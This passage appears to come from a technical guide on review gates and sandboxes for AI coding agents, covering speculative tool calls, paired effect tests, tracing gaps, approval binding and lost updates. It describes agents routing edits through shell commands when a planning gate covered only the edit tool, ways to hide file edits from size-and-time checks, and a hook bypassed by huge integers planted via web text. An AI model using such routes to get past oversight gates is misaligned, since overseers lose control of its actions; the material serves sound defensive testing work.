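Their system guesses a call by finding a similar one in the user's history. Suppose a user asked yesterday to cancel order 5121 and asks today to cancel order 5127. The two requests are almost identical, so their similarity score is high, but repeating yesterday's call would cancel the wrong order. On benchmark queries, wrong guesses had similarity scores as high as 0.9995 out of 1. A threshold of 0.9 would still have let through 33% to 60% of them.

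Song and colleagues then compared three policies in a simulation. Each run had 400 calls, nearly half of them to tools with irreversible effects, such as transferring money or deleting a database table. The figures are averages over five runs.

| Policy | Wrong irreversible actions | Early runs that did no irreversible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Run every guess | 124 | 255 |
| Run risky guesses only above a confidence threshold of 0.7 | 40 | 244 |
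| Run only tools declared safe | 0 | 214 |

The strictest policy delayed about 41 correctly guessed calls per run until the main model had confirmed them, which made runs slower.

The zero in the table was inevitable because the policy never runs a guess for a tool marked unsafe, and the simulation counts harm only from those tools. The simulation does measure how many useful guesses the policy skips and how much harm a confidence threshold allows.

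The result also depends on accurate labels. The simulation's labels were accurate by definition, but real tools often have no labels or misleading ones, as the surveys of MCP servers found. If someone had wrongly labeled the money-transfer tool as safe, even the strictest policy would have run wrongly guessed calls to it.

Even accurate labels wouldn't be enough for the lease example, because Song and colleagues count read-only calls as safe to make on a guess. They also allow calls whose effects can be compensated for. But if the harness books a hotel on a guess and then cancels, the booking still counts as an effect under the working definition of an effect-free proposal, because the hotel has received it.

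Guessing from stored history can also mix up users. When all users shared one store, between 14% and 68% of the guesses a user received came from someone else's history. If a harness ran such a guess early, it could send one customer's details to an outside service while acting for another. Giving each user a separate store prevents this, and it made the guesses only slightly less accurate.

### Which calls a harness may guess

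The working definition suggests that a harness may run a call on a guess only if dropping the guess would leave every listed observer as if the call had never happened. A high confidence score or a read-only label is not enough.

| Call | Run it on a guess? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tests or a build in a private copy, with no outbound access | Yes | Everything stays in the copy |
| Reading a file in the copy | Yes, but rarely worthwhile | Preparing the overlay usually takes longer than the read |
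| A query to the team's shared database | No, unless the database is a disposable copy | It can slow other users and appear in logs |
| A web search or other outside lookup | No, unless a local substitute answers it | The provider keeps the query |
| An email, payment, booking or server restart | No | Others notice before anyone can cancel it |
| A tool whose behavior is unknown | No | Nobody can say what a dropped guess would leave behind |

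A guess that passes this test may still need approval before its changes leave the private copy. But the harness shouldn't ask the user for permission to run a guess. If a call needs permission to run, the harness should wait until the agent requests the call.

Coding agents lose little speed under the rule, because their slowest calls are often builds and tests, which can run in a private copy. TomasuLLM achieved its speed-up while making every network call wait for the agent. An agent that mostly searches the web would lose most of the benefit of issuing calls early. Its owner might decide to let a particular search company receive unused queries, and should then record that exception in the list of observers.

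## Testing that proposals have no effects

The working definition compares a run in which the user rejects a proposal with one in which the agent never makes it. A test can produce both runs and compare what the listed observers saw.

### A paired test

Consider again the bookshop whose website and PostgreSQL database run on the owner's laptop while an agent works in a clone of the project. To find out whether rejected proposals get out of the clone, the owner could follow these steps:

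1. Write down the observers, what counts for each one, and the window. Here the observers might be the live server, the database, GitHub and the mail company. The window might run from the proposal until the next nightly backup has finished.
2. Rebuild the setup in a virtual machine, start all the programs that normally run, and save a snapshot. Start two copies from it.
3. Run the same ordinary activity in both copies, such as loading a page every minute.
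4. In the first copy, make a proposal through the harness and reject it. In the second, leave the proposal out.
5. Do a few things in both copies that would expose a delayed effect. Place an order, restart the server and run the backup.
6. Compare everything the observers saw during the window.

The snapshot has to include memory as well as files. A development server keeps loaded code, open connections and timers in memory, so two copies of the same folder can behave differently. *DeltaBox* (2026) notes that tools such as Git worktrees save files but discard the memory of running programs. In its measurements, two virtual-machine systems took about a second to save a complete checkpoint, so time is no reason to leave memory out. Each copy also needs its own test repository and its own test account at the mail company, or the copies' records will mix.

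Replaying a recorded proposal in step 4 is better than asking a language model for a new one, because models rarely do a task the same way twice. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) had a coding agent do each of 77 tasks three times and compared the programs it ran, the files it opened and the servers it contacted. Repeated runs of the same task had an average similarity of only 0.60, where 1 means the same items in the same proportions. If both copies used a live agent, most differences between them would come from the model. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U, 2026) avoided this by feeding fixed actions into a real harness with no model attached.

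Recording has to continue through the whole window, because an agent's later actions may remove the evidence of earlier ones. For this reason, *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), which tests attacks on agents in virtual machines restored from a snapshot, monitors for each target event as it happens.

| What to compare | What to record | Differences to expect anyway |
|---|---|---|
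| Files | A hash (a short fingerprint of the contents) of every file, and each change in between | Times written into log files |
| Processes | Every start and stop, with the full command | Process numbers |
| Databases | Structure, rows and the next value of each counter | Columns that store the time |
| Network | Every connection and name lookup, permitted or refused | The order of simultaneous requests |
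| CI | The runs in each test repository | Run identifiers |
| Outside providers | The request log of each test account | Request identifiers |

Suppose the rejected proposal included a test that inserts an order and then rolls it back. Files, processes and database rows match in the two copies. But the order placed in step 5 gets number 43 in the first copy and 42 in the second. The agent's test must have used the live database, probably because the clone's settings file still contains the live database's address. The check for effects would have missed this if it had neither placed the order in step 5 nor compared the database counters.

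### Measuring ordinary noise

Before the first real trial, the owner should run two copies with no proposal in either and compare them. Any differences are noise. About 20 such pairs will show the common differences, but not the rare ones.

The comparison can then ignore that noise, but it should ignore as little else as possible. If the server's log differs only in its timestamps, the comparison should skip the timestamps and keep the rest of each line. If the server sometimes restarts by itself, one extra restart after a proposal doesn't show that the proposal had an effect. A test that ignored all restarts would miss the ones a file watcher triggers, so it is better to find out why the server restarts by itself and fix that.

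*SkillSentry* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar comparison to examine skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that people install for their agents. It runs a task with and without the skill, starting from the same state each time. It discards effects that match in both runs and keeps any that appear only with the skill, affect a different target or leave a different final state. On one benchmark, the method wrongly flagged 4% of harmless skills, while scanners that had a language model read the package flagged 43% to 54%. The run without the skill accounts for only part of this difference, because the method also checks whether the advertised task needed each effect.

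They also label a test "unresolved" if the run never reached the behavior they wanted to examine. A paired test needs the same label. If the harness crashed before making the proposal, the two copies will match, but the trial should count as missing instead of passed.

### Positive controls

A test may find no differences because it can't detect them. A positive control checks for this by causing an effect on purpose. For example, the owner could point the live server's file watcher at the agent's clone, repeat a trial and confirm that the reload shows up in the comparison. Each observer needs at least one control of its own, since detecting a reload doesn't show that the test would detect an email.

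Zhao did something similar with Aegis OS, the system that gives each agent a sandboxed clone. He wrote 80 attacks in eight groups of ten, and the complete system stopped them all. He then switched off one protection at a time in a test build and ran all 80 again.

| Protection switched off | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Operating-system sandbox | 30: writes outside the workspace, password theft and direct network access |
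| Hiding of password files | 10: password theft |
| Network isolation | 10: direct network access |
| Extra approval for hooks and build scripts | 10: planted scripts |
| Barrier between organizations | 5 of the 10 attempts to cross it |
| Limits on where passwords can go | 10: misuse of permitted websites |
| Merging with other agents' edits | 10: overwritten edits |
| Conflict check before a commit | 10: half-applied commits |

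These results make the zero in the first row more credible, because they show that the attacks work when nothing stops them. In the row with five successes, switching off the barrier let five messages through to other organizations, but a second check in the file store still blocked the five attempts to fetch files. Zhao then added a second check for messages too. He points out that the pattern is neat partly because he wrote each group of attacks with one protection in mind.

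In an earlier version of the same benchmark, some tests passed for the wrong reason. On Linux, a configuration mistake hid every workspace from the programs in the sandbox. Attacks on files and passwords failed because the sandbox was broken, but the benchmark counted them as successfully blocked. It also made the opposite mistake, counting a sandbox as compromised when the sandbox had only failed to reach its network proxy. A trial should therefore include an action that ought to work, such as an edit inside the clone, as well as actions that ought to fail.

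Toyoda and colleagues' software runs one such check before it starts measuring. It issues an action that the policy must deny, and continues only after the control has refused the action and the refusal has appeared in the log. The equivalent for a review gate is to submit a proposal that the test harness rejects automatically, then check that the rejection reached the log.

In *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, Shaw (2026) planted many small faults in his own system, Oathpost, to measure how well its tests would detect them. Oathpost checks agents' tool calls against a policy at four different places. One kind of fault dropped an argument from a call before the check. The tests detected all 217 cases, but in 97 of them the policy's decision was the same with or without the argument, and only a comparison of the recorded requests exposed the fault. A paired test should therefore compare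 the content each observer received, not just the number of approvals and rejections.

### Instruments and their blind spots

Programs open files, start other programs and make connections through system calls to the operating system. Recording these calls gives the broadest view of what happened on a machine. In an example from Bühler and colleagues, an agent runs a script because of an instruction in a malicious skill. The agent's own log shows one command that finished normally, while the system calls show the script opening a private key and connecting to an outside server.

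The tool AgentSpy records the agent's user account and the processes the agent starts. That suits its purpose but would miss the most important case here, a live server that reloads the agent's code. The developer started that server before the agent's session, so it isn't one of the agent's processes. A paired test should trace every process on the machine, and the untouched pairs will show how much noise this adds.

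System-call tracing has other gaps:

- To keep its logs manageable, AgentSpy omits most calls on files that are already open. The log shows that a program opened a file for writing but not what it wrote.
- A record of a connection doesn't include the content, which the program has usually encrypted.
- A tracer can miss whole types of activity. Toyoda and colleagues tested ActPlane, a tool that enforces rules inside the kernel, on 15 actions. It checked seven of them. It missed the seven calls to tool servers and one network message because it had no hook in the right place.

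Comparing files before and after a trial catches changes that the tracer misses, provided it reads the files' contents. To save time, Aegis OS skips most files whose size and modification time haven't changed. Zhao notes that an agent can hide an edit from this check by keeping the file the same size and restoring its old modification time. Aegis OS just leaves the hidden edit uncommitted, but a test that used the same check would wrongly pass. Even a full comparison can't detect that a program read a file, or that it created one and deleted it a second later.

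A firewall that refuses connections by default can log each refusal, which shows what the agent's programs tried to contact. The log doesn't show what a program would have done once connected, such as logging in to a server and then uploading a file. To observe these later steps, the test can redirect the connection to a local server that accepts everything and records it, as Zhao did to check whether any passwords leaked. Neither method covers programs that communicate through sockets on the same machine, because those messages never reach the firewall.

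Markers help the owner detect observers that the owner can't trace. A marker file is a decoy with a unique name that no normal task needs, so any access to it is worth investigating. A marker address is a web or email address that exists only in one proposal. If a request arrives there, some person or program has read the proposal and acted on it. The owner can also search every log, database and test account for the marker's text.

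A marker can't reveal an observer who reads a proposal and does nothing, or a provider that stores it where the owner can't search. A text search will also miss a proposal that a program has compressed or summarized. A hit isn't always a failure, since a virus scanner may open every new file. Li and colleagues likewise treat contact with a decoy as an observation and look for a completed harmful effect before they call a skill unsafe.

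### Trying every route to a change

Recorded proposals usually reach the gate through the agent's editing tool, so the trials also need to cover the other ways the agent can change a file.

Thupakula (2026), in *Before the First Edit?*, examined a related kind of gate. It holds an agent's first edit, asks a language model for a plan, and gives the agent the plan before work continues. He separates five events that people tend to treat as one:

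- The gate is active for this run.
- The agent makes a request that the gate's rule covers.
- The gate fires.
- The plan reaches the agent.
- The contents of a source file change.

For a review gate, the fourth event would be the user's decision. Logging all five events shows where a failure began. If a file changed and the gate never fired, the rule was too narrow. If the gate fired and the file changed before the user answered, the harness didn't wait.

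Thupakula tested three rules on 13 actions in each of three software projects. He hashed the files before and after each action and found that 24 of the 39 actions changed the project's source code.

| When the gate fires | Fired before a source change | Fired with no source change |
|---|---|---|
| On requests to the editing tool | 3 of 24 | 6 of 15 |
| On those, and on commands containing certain text | 9 of 24 | 9 of 15 |
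| On every request | 24 of 24 | 15 of 15 |

The other changes came from ordinary commands that copied or moved a file, or ran a short Python script. One command reported an error but changed the file anyway, so an error message doesn't prove that nothing happened. Thupakula deliberately chose difficult actions, so 3 in 24 is not an estimate of how often a gate works in practice.

Agents do take these other routes. Thupakula also studied 500 published runs of a harness called Pi with a planning gate of this kind. The gate never fired in 239 of them, and 136 of those ended with a change to an existing Python file. In 128 of the 136, the agent had tried to change such a file with the editing tool and received an error. In 90 of those 128, the agent then ran a shell command that appeared to write to the same file. The published records don't include the files at each step, so he could confirm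 the moment of change in only seven runs, where the agent happened to read the same lines just before and after the command. The likely explanation is that the agent used the shell, which the gate didn't cover, because the editing tool had failed.

His own live agents never did this. In his last experiment, agents changed Python code in 15 of 76 runs, and the plan came first every time. But the first change in all 15 runs went through the editing tool, so this result is not evidence about changes made through the shell.

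Toyoda and colleagues describe a wider set of 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect. They compare the control's log with the kernel's records to classify each action as checked, bypassed or prevented. In one setup, they combined the harness's own permission checks with a gateway in front of its tool servers. This setup checked all seven calls to tool servers, but the other eight actions, which included writing files, starting programs and reading passwords, took effect unchecked. Their experiments tested only four of the 15 paths, so their claims about the other 11 come from analysis.

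The owner could use these two lists to design trials in which the agent changes a file with the editing tool, with a shell command, and with a script it has just written. In other trials, the agent should start a background process that outlives the command, schedule a job for later, and call each connected tool server. In some trials the gate won't fire, so there will be nothing to reject. The test should then continue as if the user had never answered, and count any difference as a failure.

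### What 300 clean trials can show

Suppose each proposal has the same probability $p$ of causing an effect that the test can detect. The probability of no effects in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

For 300 trials, $1 - 0.05^{1/300}$ is 0.0099, or about 1%. If the true rate of effects were any higher, all 300 trials would show no effects less than 5% of the time.

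| Clean trials | 95% upper bound | Failures this allows in 10,000 proposals |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 300 | 0.99% | 99 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

A team whose agents make 10,000 proposals a month could therefore pass a 300-trial test and still have about 100 proposals a month take effect before anyone approves them. The true number may well be zero, but the test can't show that. A hundred unapproved page reloads a month might be acceptable, but a hundred unapproved payments would not be.

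The bound also covers only effects that the test detects. If positive controls suggest that the test detects four effects in five, the bound for all effects rises from 1% to about 1.2%.

Trials are rarely independent. Replaying one recorded proposal 300 times mostly repeats a single trial. If a series consists of ten different proposals run 30 times each, and the outcome depends only on the proposal, the series amounts to ten trials and the bound is 26%. Using a live model doesn't necessarily help. In one of Thupakula's experiments, agents ran each task twice with different random seeds, and the two runs took identical actions in 108 of 120 pairs. All the trials may also share a fault. If someone forgot to start the nightly job in the virtual machine, all 300 trials will miss whatever that job does.

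The trials also have to resemble the agent's real work. If 1% of its proposals are database migrations, a random sample of 300 will contain about three. Three clean trials give an upper bound of 63% for migrations, which is nearly useless for what may be the most dangerous type of proposal. It makes sense to test and calculate a bound for each risky type separately.

This arithmetic doesn't apply when someone is trying to get past the gate, because the formula assumes that proposals arrive more or less at random. An attacker looks for one that works and uses it every time. Shaw found an example while testing a policy that limited a search to 100 results. When a call asked for $10^{30}$, three of the four checkpoints refused it. The fourth, a hook for coding agents, couldn't process such a large whole number and never consulted the policy. By default, the hook didn't stop the call and only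 increased a counter. Any whole number of $2^{53}$ or more had this effect, and so did its negative. A random sample of ordinary calls might never include such a number, but an attacker could plant text on a web page telling the agent to use one.

A set of 1,360 automatically generated cases found the fault that Shaw's hand-written tests had missed. It takes little effort to add generated cases with extreme values, strange file names and very long inputs to a paired test, but they can't supply a failure rate for attacks. Zhao's 80 blocked attacks weren't a random sample of what a future attacker might try, so the 3.7% bound that the formula would give for them would be meaningless.

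### Complete mediation and proof

Complete mediation is an old requirement in security engineering that every access go through a check. For a review gate, it means that an agent can affect a listed observer only by passing the gate. If that is true and the gate always waits for approval, no proposal can affect a listed observer before it is approved, regardless of how many proposals arrive or who wrote them.

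Complete mediation is hard to establish by inspecting tool calls, as the experiments with different routes show. A barrier in the operating system is more promising, because if the system refuses every write outside the clone, nobody has to list the commands that can write. Complete mediation also guarantees only that the check happens. Toyoda and colleagues caution that this doesn't mean the control made the right decision.

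Given complete mediation, mathematical proof can cover cases too numerous to test. In *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?*, Zheng, Song and colleagues (2026) prove results about harnesses that save an agent's state, split its work into branches, return to an earlier state or combine branches.

In their example, an agent has to buy one laptop for a school. It saves a checkpoint and asks for approval, and the school approves. The agent then chooses supplier R and authorizes payment. Next it restores the checkpoint to look at supplier L, and merges the L branch into its current work. A harness that checks only the restored files might request approval again or also buy from L.

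Their checker works from a record that the agent can't modify. When the agent asks to fork, restore or merge, the checker lists every way the task could still finish within the school's rules, counting the approvals and payments already authorized. It then removes any sequence of calls that would make a still-required result impossible. Removing one sequence can make another fail this test, so the checker repeats the step until no remaining sequence fails. The harness may allow any sequence that remains. If none remain, the checker refuses the request and returns a proof that no set of rules could have made it safe.

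Two plans that are safe separately can fail this test together. Suppose a team wants to keep two release options open: a normal release, which needs approval before deployment, and an emergency release, in which the team deploys first and files a report afterwards. If the harness allows deployment before approval, the normal release can no longer finish properly, and if it blocks deployment until approval, the emergency release is impossible, so the checker rejects the combination.

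Zheng and colleagues prove that the checker is exact: it accepts a request if and only if some safe way to carry it out exists. They also prove that this guarantee still holds after later calls, further forks and restores, and restarts. Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, has checked the core of these proofs for tasks with calls in a fixed order, and the paper proves the extension to calls in any order. The checker took at most 54 milliseconds on accepted requests with up to 128 possible results.

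The proofs rest on several assumptions about the harness and the services it uses:

- Every tool call goes through the trusted part of the harness.
- The list of calls and actions registered with the checker matches what the agent's tools really do.
- Each update to the record happens completely or not at all, even if the machine crashes.
- The agent can't alter the record, the rules or the approvals.
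- Outside services can say whether an action finished, or can receive the same request twice without acting twice.

The first assumption is complete mediation again, and a test like the one by Toyoda and colleagues can check for violations. The second assumption is easy to get wrong. If the bookshop registers "create a key" and nobody knows that the mail company also sends a notice to every administrator, the proof holds for the registered action, but the notices still go out. The theorems also cover only authorized tool calls. A server doesn't make such a call when it reloads a changed file, so a harness could satisfy every theorem and still have the problem that Steve reported in Cursor. A paired test would catch that reload the first time it ran.

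### Acceptance and retesting

The owner should write the acceptance criteria before the first trial, when there is no result to defend. These would be reasonable for the bookshop:

- Untouched pairs differ only in ways that the owner has listed and can explain.
- The test catches every positive control, both before and after the main series.
- The trials cover every route by which the agent can act, and none of them remains unresolved.
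- At least 300 different proposals produce no unexplained difference, with a separate count for migrations and other risky types.
- For payments, emails and deletions, a barrier outside the agent's control blocks the action until approval, whatever the trial results.

One unexplained difference should stop the series of trials until someone finds its cause. Repeating the trial until it passes would ignore a possible effect of the proposal. After a fix, the count restarts from zero because the earlier trials tested a different system.

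A passing test covers only the setup the owner tested, and small changes to that setup can invalidate the result. ActPlane, for example, worked on one version of the Linux kernel but failed to load on two others that Toyoda and colleagues tried, so a routine system update could have removed its protection.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New editor extension, language server or build tool | The trigger inventory, and trials for the file types it handles |
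| New or edited CI workflow | Trials that push a branch or open a pull request |
| New tool server, or an update to one | Trials that call its tools, with a check of the provider's log |
| New password, key or permitted address | Network trials and their positive controls |
| New version of the harness | The whole series |
| New model | Trials with a live agent, since it may choose different routes |
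| Operating-system update | All positive controls, then a sample of ordinary trials |

People forget to retest, so it helps to automate the reminder. Toyoda and colleagues record the exact version of the harness, the control, the test actions and the monitoring tool with each result. The bookshop's harness could keep a similar list that also includes extensions, workflows and tool servers, and check it against the installed versions at each startup. If something has changed since the tests last passed, the harness can limit the agent to reading files and writing diffs in memory until someone reruns the tests.

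## Committing exactly what was approved

A gate that holds back every effect can still fail if the reviewer approves a harmful action because the request didn't show what it would do, or if the harness commits something other than what the reviewer approved.

### Showing the reviewer what happens

A command's text can leave out its most important effects. In an example from *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an agent to delete old build output and recompile a project. The agent proposes `make clean && make`, which follows instructions in the project's Makefile. The `clean` instructions delete only the `build` folder in one workspace but delete the source code and Git history in another, and a reviewer who reads only the command can't tell which will happen.

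Wu and colleagues built CAPER, which runs each shell command before deciding whether to allow it:

1. CAPER saves a snapshot of the container in which the agent works. The container has no network access.
2. It runs the command there, records the system calls and holds back the output.
3. It turns the recording into a short report of the command's effects.
4. A second language model, the approver, reads the user's request, the conversation, the command and the report, and makes a decision.
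5. If the approver allows the command, the container keeps its new state and the agent receives the output. Otherwise CAPER restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

For the two Makefiles, the report would list either the deleted source files or only the old build output.

The report has to be short enough to read. The median recording was 62.5 kilobytes, mostly routine activity such as loading program libraries, while the median report was 0.9 kilobytes. The report lists lasting file changes, with a diff for small text files, as well as connection attempts, reads of password files and any output. It also names files that a process read before it produced output or tried to connect. In one test, a script that was supposed to check a project's dependencies read the `.env` file and tried to contact outside servers. Nothing in the command suggested this, but the approver saw it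 in the report and blocked the script.

### How well it works

Wu and colleagues tested CAPER on two benchmarks. SABER has 682 development tasks in which an agent can easily cause harm, for example by leaking a password. YoloFS-Ext, adapted from the YoloFS experiments, has 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking tool also deletes or overwrites a protected file. Each of these has a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool, so blocking the twin's command is always a mistake.

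| System | Harmful outcomes, SABER | Harmful outcomes, YoloFS-Ext | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% | Not applicable |
| Four checkers that read the command's text | 15.0% to 18.8% | 62.7% to 94.1% | 0% to 15.7% |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| YoloFS | 21.2% | 35.3% | Not applicable |
| CAPER | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The SABER figures use a corrected version of the benchmark's scoring. Under the original scoring, CAPER's rate was 9.0% and the next best system's was 16.0%.

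The comparison with YoloFS is a little unfair because the test counted damage in the staged files, and YoloFS keeps staged changes off the real disk until a person reviews them. The test does show that relying on the agent to notice its own mistakes is unreliable. In 36 of the 102 dangerous tasks, the agent undid nothing, and 33 of those 36 ended in harm.

The researchers also varied what the approver could see on YoloFS-Ext:

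| The approver sees | Harmful outcomes | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Those, and a model's prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Those, and the observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| The same, without file diffs | 13.7% | 2.9% |

Predicting the effects prevented about as much harm as observing them, with a difference of only four tasks. But the approver still blocked most of the harmless tools. The diffs mattered for overwritten files, which the report otherwise shows only as a change in size.

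A good report doesn't make up for a poor reviewer. When a weaker model approved actions, the report cut wrongly blocked twins from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harmful outcomes rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. The experiments didn't include human reviewers, who may also skim. Wu and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts.

CAPER made the agent safer on SABER, but the agent also safely completed fewer tasks (48.6%, compared with 57.4% without approval) and more often declined or stopped to ask. The delay was small, because the approver took about three seconds with or without the report and the sandbox added about half a second to an allowed command.

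### Running a proposal without letting it take effect

A command that CAPER blocks has already run, but it can still be effect-free under the working definition. Its file changes disappear with the container, and it can't send anything over the network. The agent receives the reason for the block but not the command's output.

As with any private copy, the command is free of effects only if the container can't reach the live project folder or database. Wu and colleagues warn that their rollback covers only the container's own files. CAPER reviews only shell commands and leaves file edits to the harness, so edits need their own gate. Neither benchmark included an attacker trying to get around CAPER.

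CAPER runs an allowed command only once and keeps the result that the approver judged. If a harness instead discards the trial and repeats the command on the live system, the result may differ from the one approved, because the second run may find different files or a different date. Where possible, the harness should commit the reviewed result, such as the finished files from a build. A migration has to run again on the live data, so the harness needs to check that the live database still matches the one in the trial.

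### Lost updates

Even a finished set of files can be out of date by the time the harness commits it. Suppose an agent starts work in a clone of the bookshop's website at 10:00. At 10:20 the owner corrects the postage rate in the live copy of `checkout.js`. At 10:30 the owner approves the agent's new version of that file, which adds gift wrapping. If the harness copies the agent's file over the live one, it also restores the old postage rate.

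Programmers call this a lost update. The diff may not reveal this to the owner, because a comparison with the 10:00 version shows only the agent's edits. The same thing can happen in an editor if the agent replaces a whole file while the user has unsaved changes in it.

To prevent lost updates, the harness records the version of every file when the agent starts. At commit, it compares this base version, the live file and the agent's file.

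| Changed since the base version | What the harness does |
|---|---|
| Only the agent's file | Uses the agent's file |
| Only the live file | Keeps the live file |
| Both, in different places | Merges them, reruns the tests and shows the result to the reviewer |
| Both, in the same place | Stops and returns the proposal to the agent |

Zhao's Aegis OS makes these comparisons for the whole proposal before it changes any live file. If it finds even one conflict, it commits none of the proposal and gives the agent the conflicting line numbers.

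Merge conflicts are common. *AgenticFlict* (2026) simulated merging more than 107,000 pull requests from coding agents and found that 27.67% conflicted with their target branch. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (Xu, Subramanian and Karthik, 2026) merged pairs of agents' pull requests that were open at the same time and found conflicts in 19.8% of pairs from the same agent product and 41.7% of pairs from different ones. About 42% of the recorded conflicts were over whole files, such as when one agent edited a file that another had deleted.

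These counts cover only conflicts that Git can detect in the text. Xu and colleagues distinguish two other kinds. In a build conflict, the text merges but the program no longer compiles, for example when one change adds a required input to a function and the other calls it the old way. In a semantic conflict, the program compiles but the two changes rely on contradictory assumptions. Aegis OS can run a command such as a compiler check on the merged files before it commits them. In Zhao's tests, this check caught all ten planted conflicts between edits to different lines, but a compiler won't detect that two changes each apply the same discount.

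Some shared editors avoid conflicts with a data structure called a CRDT, which records each insertion and deletion separately and combines them the same way on every copy. *AgentRoom* (2026) uses one to let several agents edit the same files at once. The CRDT guarantees that copies which have received the same edits will match, and it prevents one writer from erasing another's work. But the combined text may be something nobody wrote or approved, so a review gate should treat it as a new proposal.

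### When a change elsewhere matters

An agent's edit can also become wrong when someone changes a file the agent only read. If the agent relied on `tax.js` to write a new checkout page and the owner then changes the tax rules in that file, the page may now be wrong even though the two edits don't overlap.

*Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes STORM, which records the version of every file an agent reads. If any of those files has changed when the agent tries to write, STORM rejects the write and tells the agent what changed. On one set of coding projects, teams of agents using STORM passed an average of 82.5% of each project's tests, compared with 63.8% for teams that worked in separate worktrees and merged at the end. But STORM has all the agents write to one shared folder, where a running server could load an edit before it is reviewed.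 A team with a review gate can keep the separate worktrees and apply STORM's check at commit.

The list of files has to be complete. *CoAgent* (2026) reports that an earlier system, which reconstructed agents' reads from network traffic, missed 74% of the reads in its coding tests. Tracing at the operating-system level also covers reads by shell commands.

Checking versions also produces false alarms. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, give the example of an agent that proposes to promote a data snapshot because it has passed validation. If validation then fails, the promotion is unsafe. If someone only updates an audit field, the version changes but the promotion is still safe. They tested several checks on a PostgreSQL database in which another program made changes at the worst moment:

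| Check at commit | Harmless changes that blocked the action | Unsafe writes |
|---|---|---|
| Has anything in the system changed? | 100% | 0% |
| Has the record changed? | 80% | 0% |
| Do the stated safety conditions still hold? | 0% | 0% |

The test deliberately created these changes, so 80% isn't a forecast of how often a version check would interrupt a real team. The last row covers only conditions that someone had written down, and all five additional hazards outside those conditions got through. For most file edits I would use the version check, since a false alarm requires only another look. Conditions suit records that change all the time, provided a person can list what makes the action safe.

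The experiment also suggests that the harness should record the base version itself. When the researchers relied on the version number in the model's proposal, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes because some models wrote the wrong number. The check and the write should also happen together. When the other program acted between a separate check and the write that came just after it, 45.5% of writes were unsafe, the same as with no check. A database can check and write in one statement. For files, the harness can assemble the new version in a separate folder and switch the server to it while the user's editor is briefly closed or locked.

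### Using an approval once

An approval should name one exact version of an action and expire after use. *HGC* (2026) separates approving a request from sending it. Each approval covers a particular version of the request and lets the system send it at most once, after a final check immediately before sending. According to Anthropic, Claude Code has a related safeguard that can deny an action if a hook (a script the user has attached to the harness) changes it after the server has reviewed it in auto mode.

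Terraform, whose plan and apply steps came up earlier, combines several of these ideas. A user can save a plan to a file, and according to HashiCorp's instructions, applying that file performs exactly the actions listed. A reply in the forum thread *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"* explains that the plan includes the serial number of Terraform's record of the infrastructure, and that this number rises whenever Terraform saves a new record. If the number has changed since the plan was made, Terraform won't apply it. In another thread, *Terraform show and Saved plan is stale (while apply is running)*, a user got the "stale" error from a plan they were already applying, so the check also makes it hard to use a plan twice.

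The serial number changes only when Terraform updates its record of the infrastructure. If a colleague changes a server by hand, the number stays the same until the next update, and Terraform may still apply the old plan.

### Approving everything that will run

Comparing the approved file with the live version isn't enough if the file depends on others. A workflow called `deploy.yml` might contain little more than the command `terraform apply`, while other files determine which servers and permissions that command creates. If a colleague edits one of those files after the review, `deploy.yml` still matches the approved version, but the deployment does something different.

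Hossen (2026), in *When the Approved File Is Unchanged*, measured how often the files that a main file depends on change in ordinary development while the main file stays the same. He chose 20 public repositories with this structure and listed by hand the files that determine what each main file does. Of 5,251 commits, 542 changed at least one listed file, and 296 of those (54.6%) left the main file unchanged. One repository accounted for 130 of the 296, and without it the share falls to 43.6%. Because he selected repositories with this structure, the figures don't describe repositories in general, but checking only the main file would miss many relevant changes.

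His remedy is to tie the approval to the whole set of files. The gate computes a hash of each file, lists the paths and hashes in a fixed order, and hashes that list. Before the run, it repeats the calculation on the current files. If any file has changed, the final hash is different and the gate requires approval again. If a tool loads every file in a folder, the gate also has to record which files the folder contains, or it would miss a new one.

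In three demonstrations, a check of the main file accepted a changed project that a check of the whole set refused. Checking the whole set requires more frequent review. An approval meant to last, such as permission to run a certain deployment command, would need renewing after about one commit in ten. Checking only the main file would have required 246 renewals instead of 542, but it would have missed the other 296 changes.

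Deciding which files belong in the set is the difficult part. Hossen asked Codex and Claude Code to choose the files for four tasks. In 59 of 62 runs, their sets covered all the files he had listed, although many included unnecessary ones. Two of the other three sets, both for a Terraform deployment, left out every Terraform file, yet they had correct hashes and looked as complete as the rest. For that deployment, 16 runs produced five different sets.

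Hossen therefore recommends that the gate compute the hashes and take the list from a source it can check. A saved Terraform plan contains the configuration it came from. For other tools, the team can write the list into a reviewed file or include whole folders. A recording of the trial run, like CAPER's, could help find missing files, though a single run may not read everything a later run would.

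For a deployment that runs once, a simpler method is for the reviewer to approve a Git commit and the harness to run exactly that commit from a fresh copy. This covers every file in the repository, but any later change ends the approval, so it doesn't suit permissions that are meant to last. Neither method covers packages, passwords or the state of a cloud account, which aren't in the repository.

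### Changes that act later

Some approved changes take effect only some time after the harness commits them. An edit to a release script might sit unused until Friday, when the script runs with the key that publishes the website. A new Git hook runs at the user's next Git commit, and a new workflow may run at the next push.

Docker warns that `git diff` doesn't show changes to Git hooks, so reviewers have to inspect the hooks folder separately. It advises checking hooks, CI files, build files and editor tasks before committing, building or opening the project.

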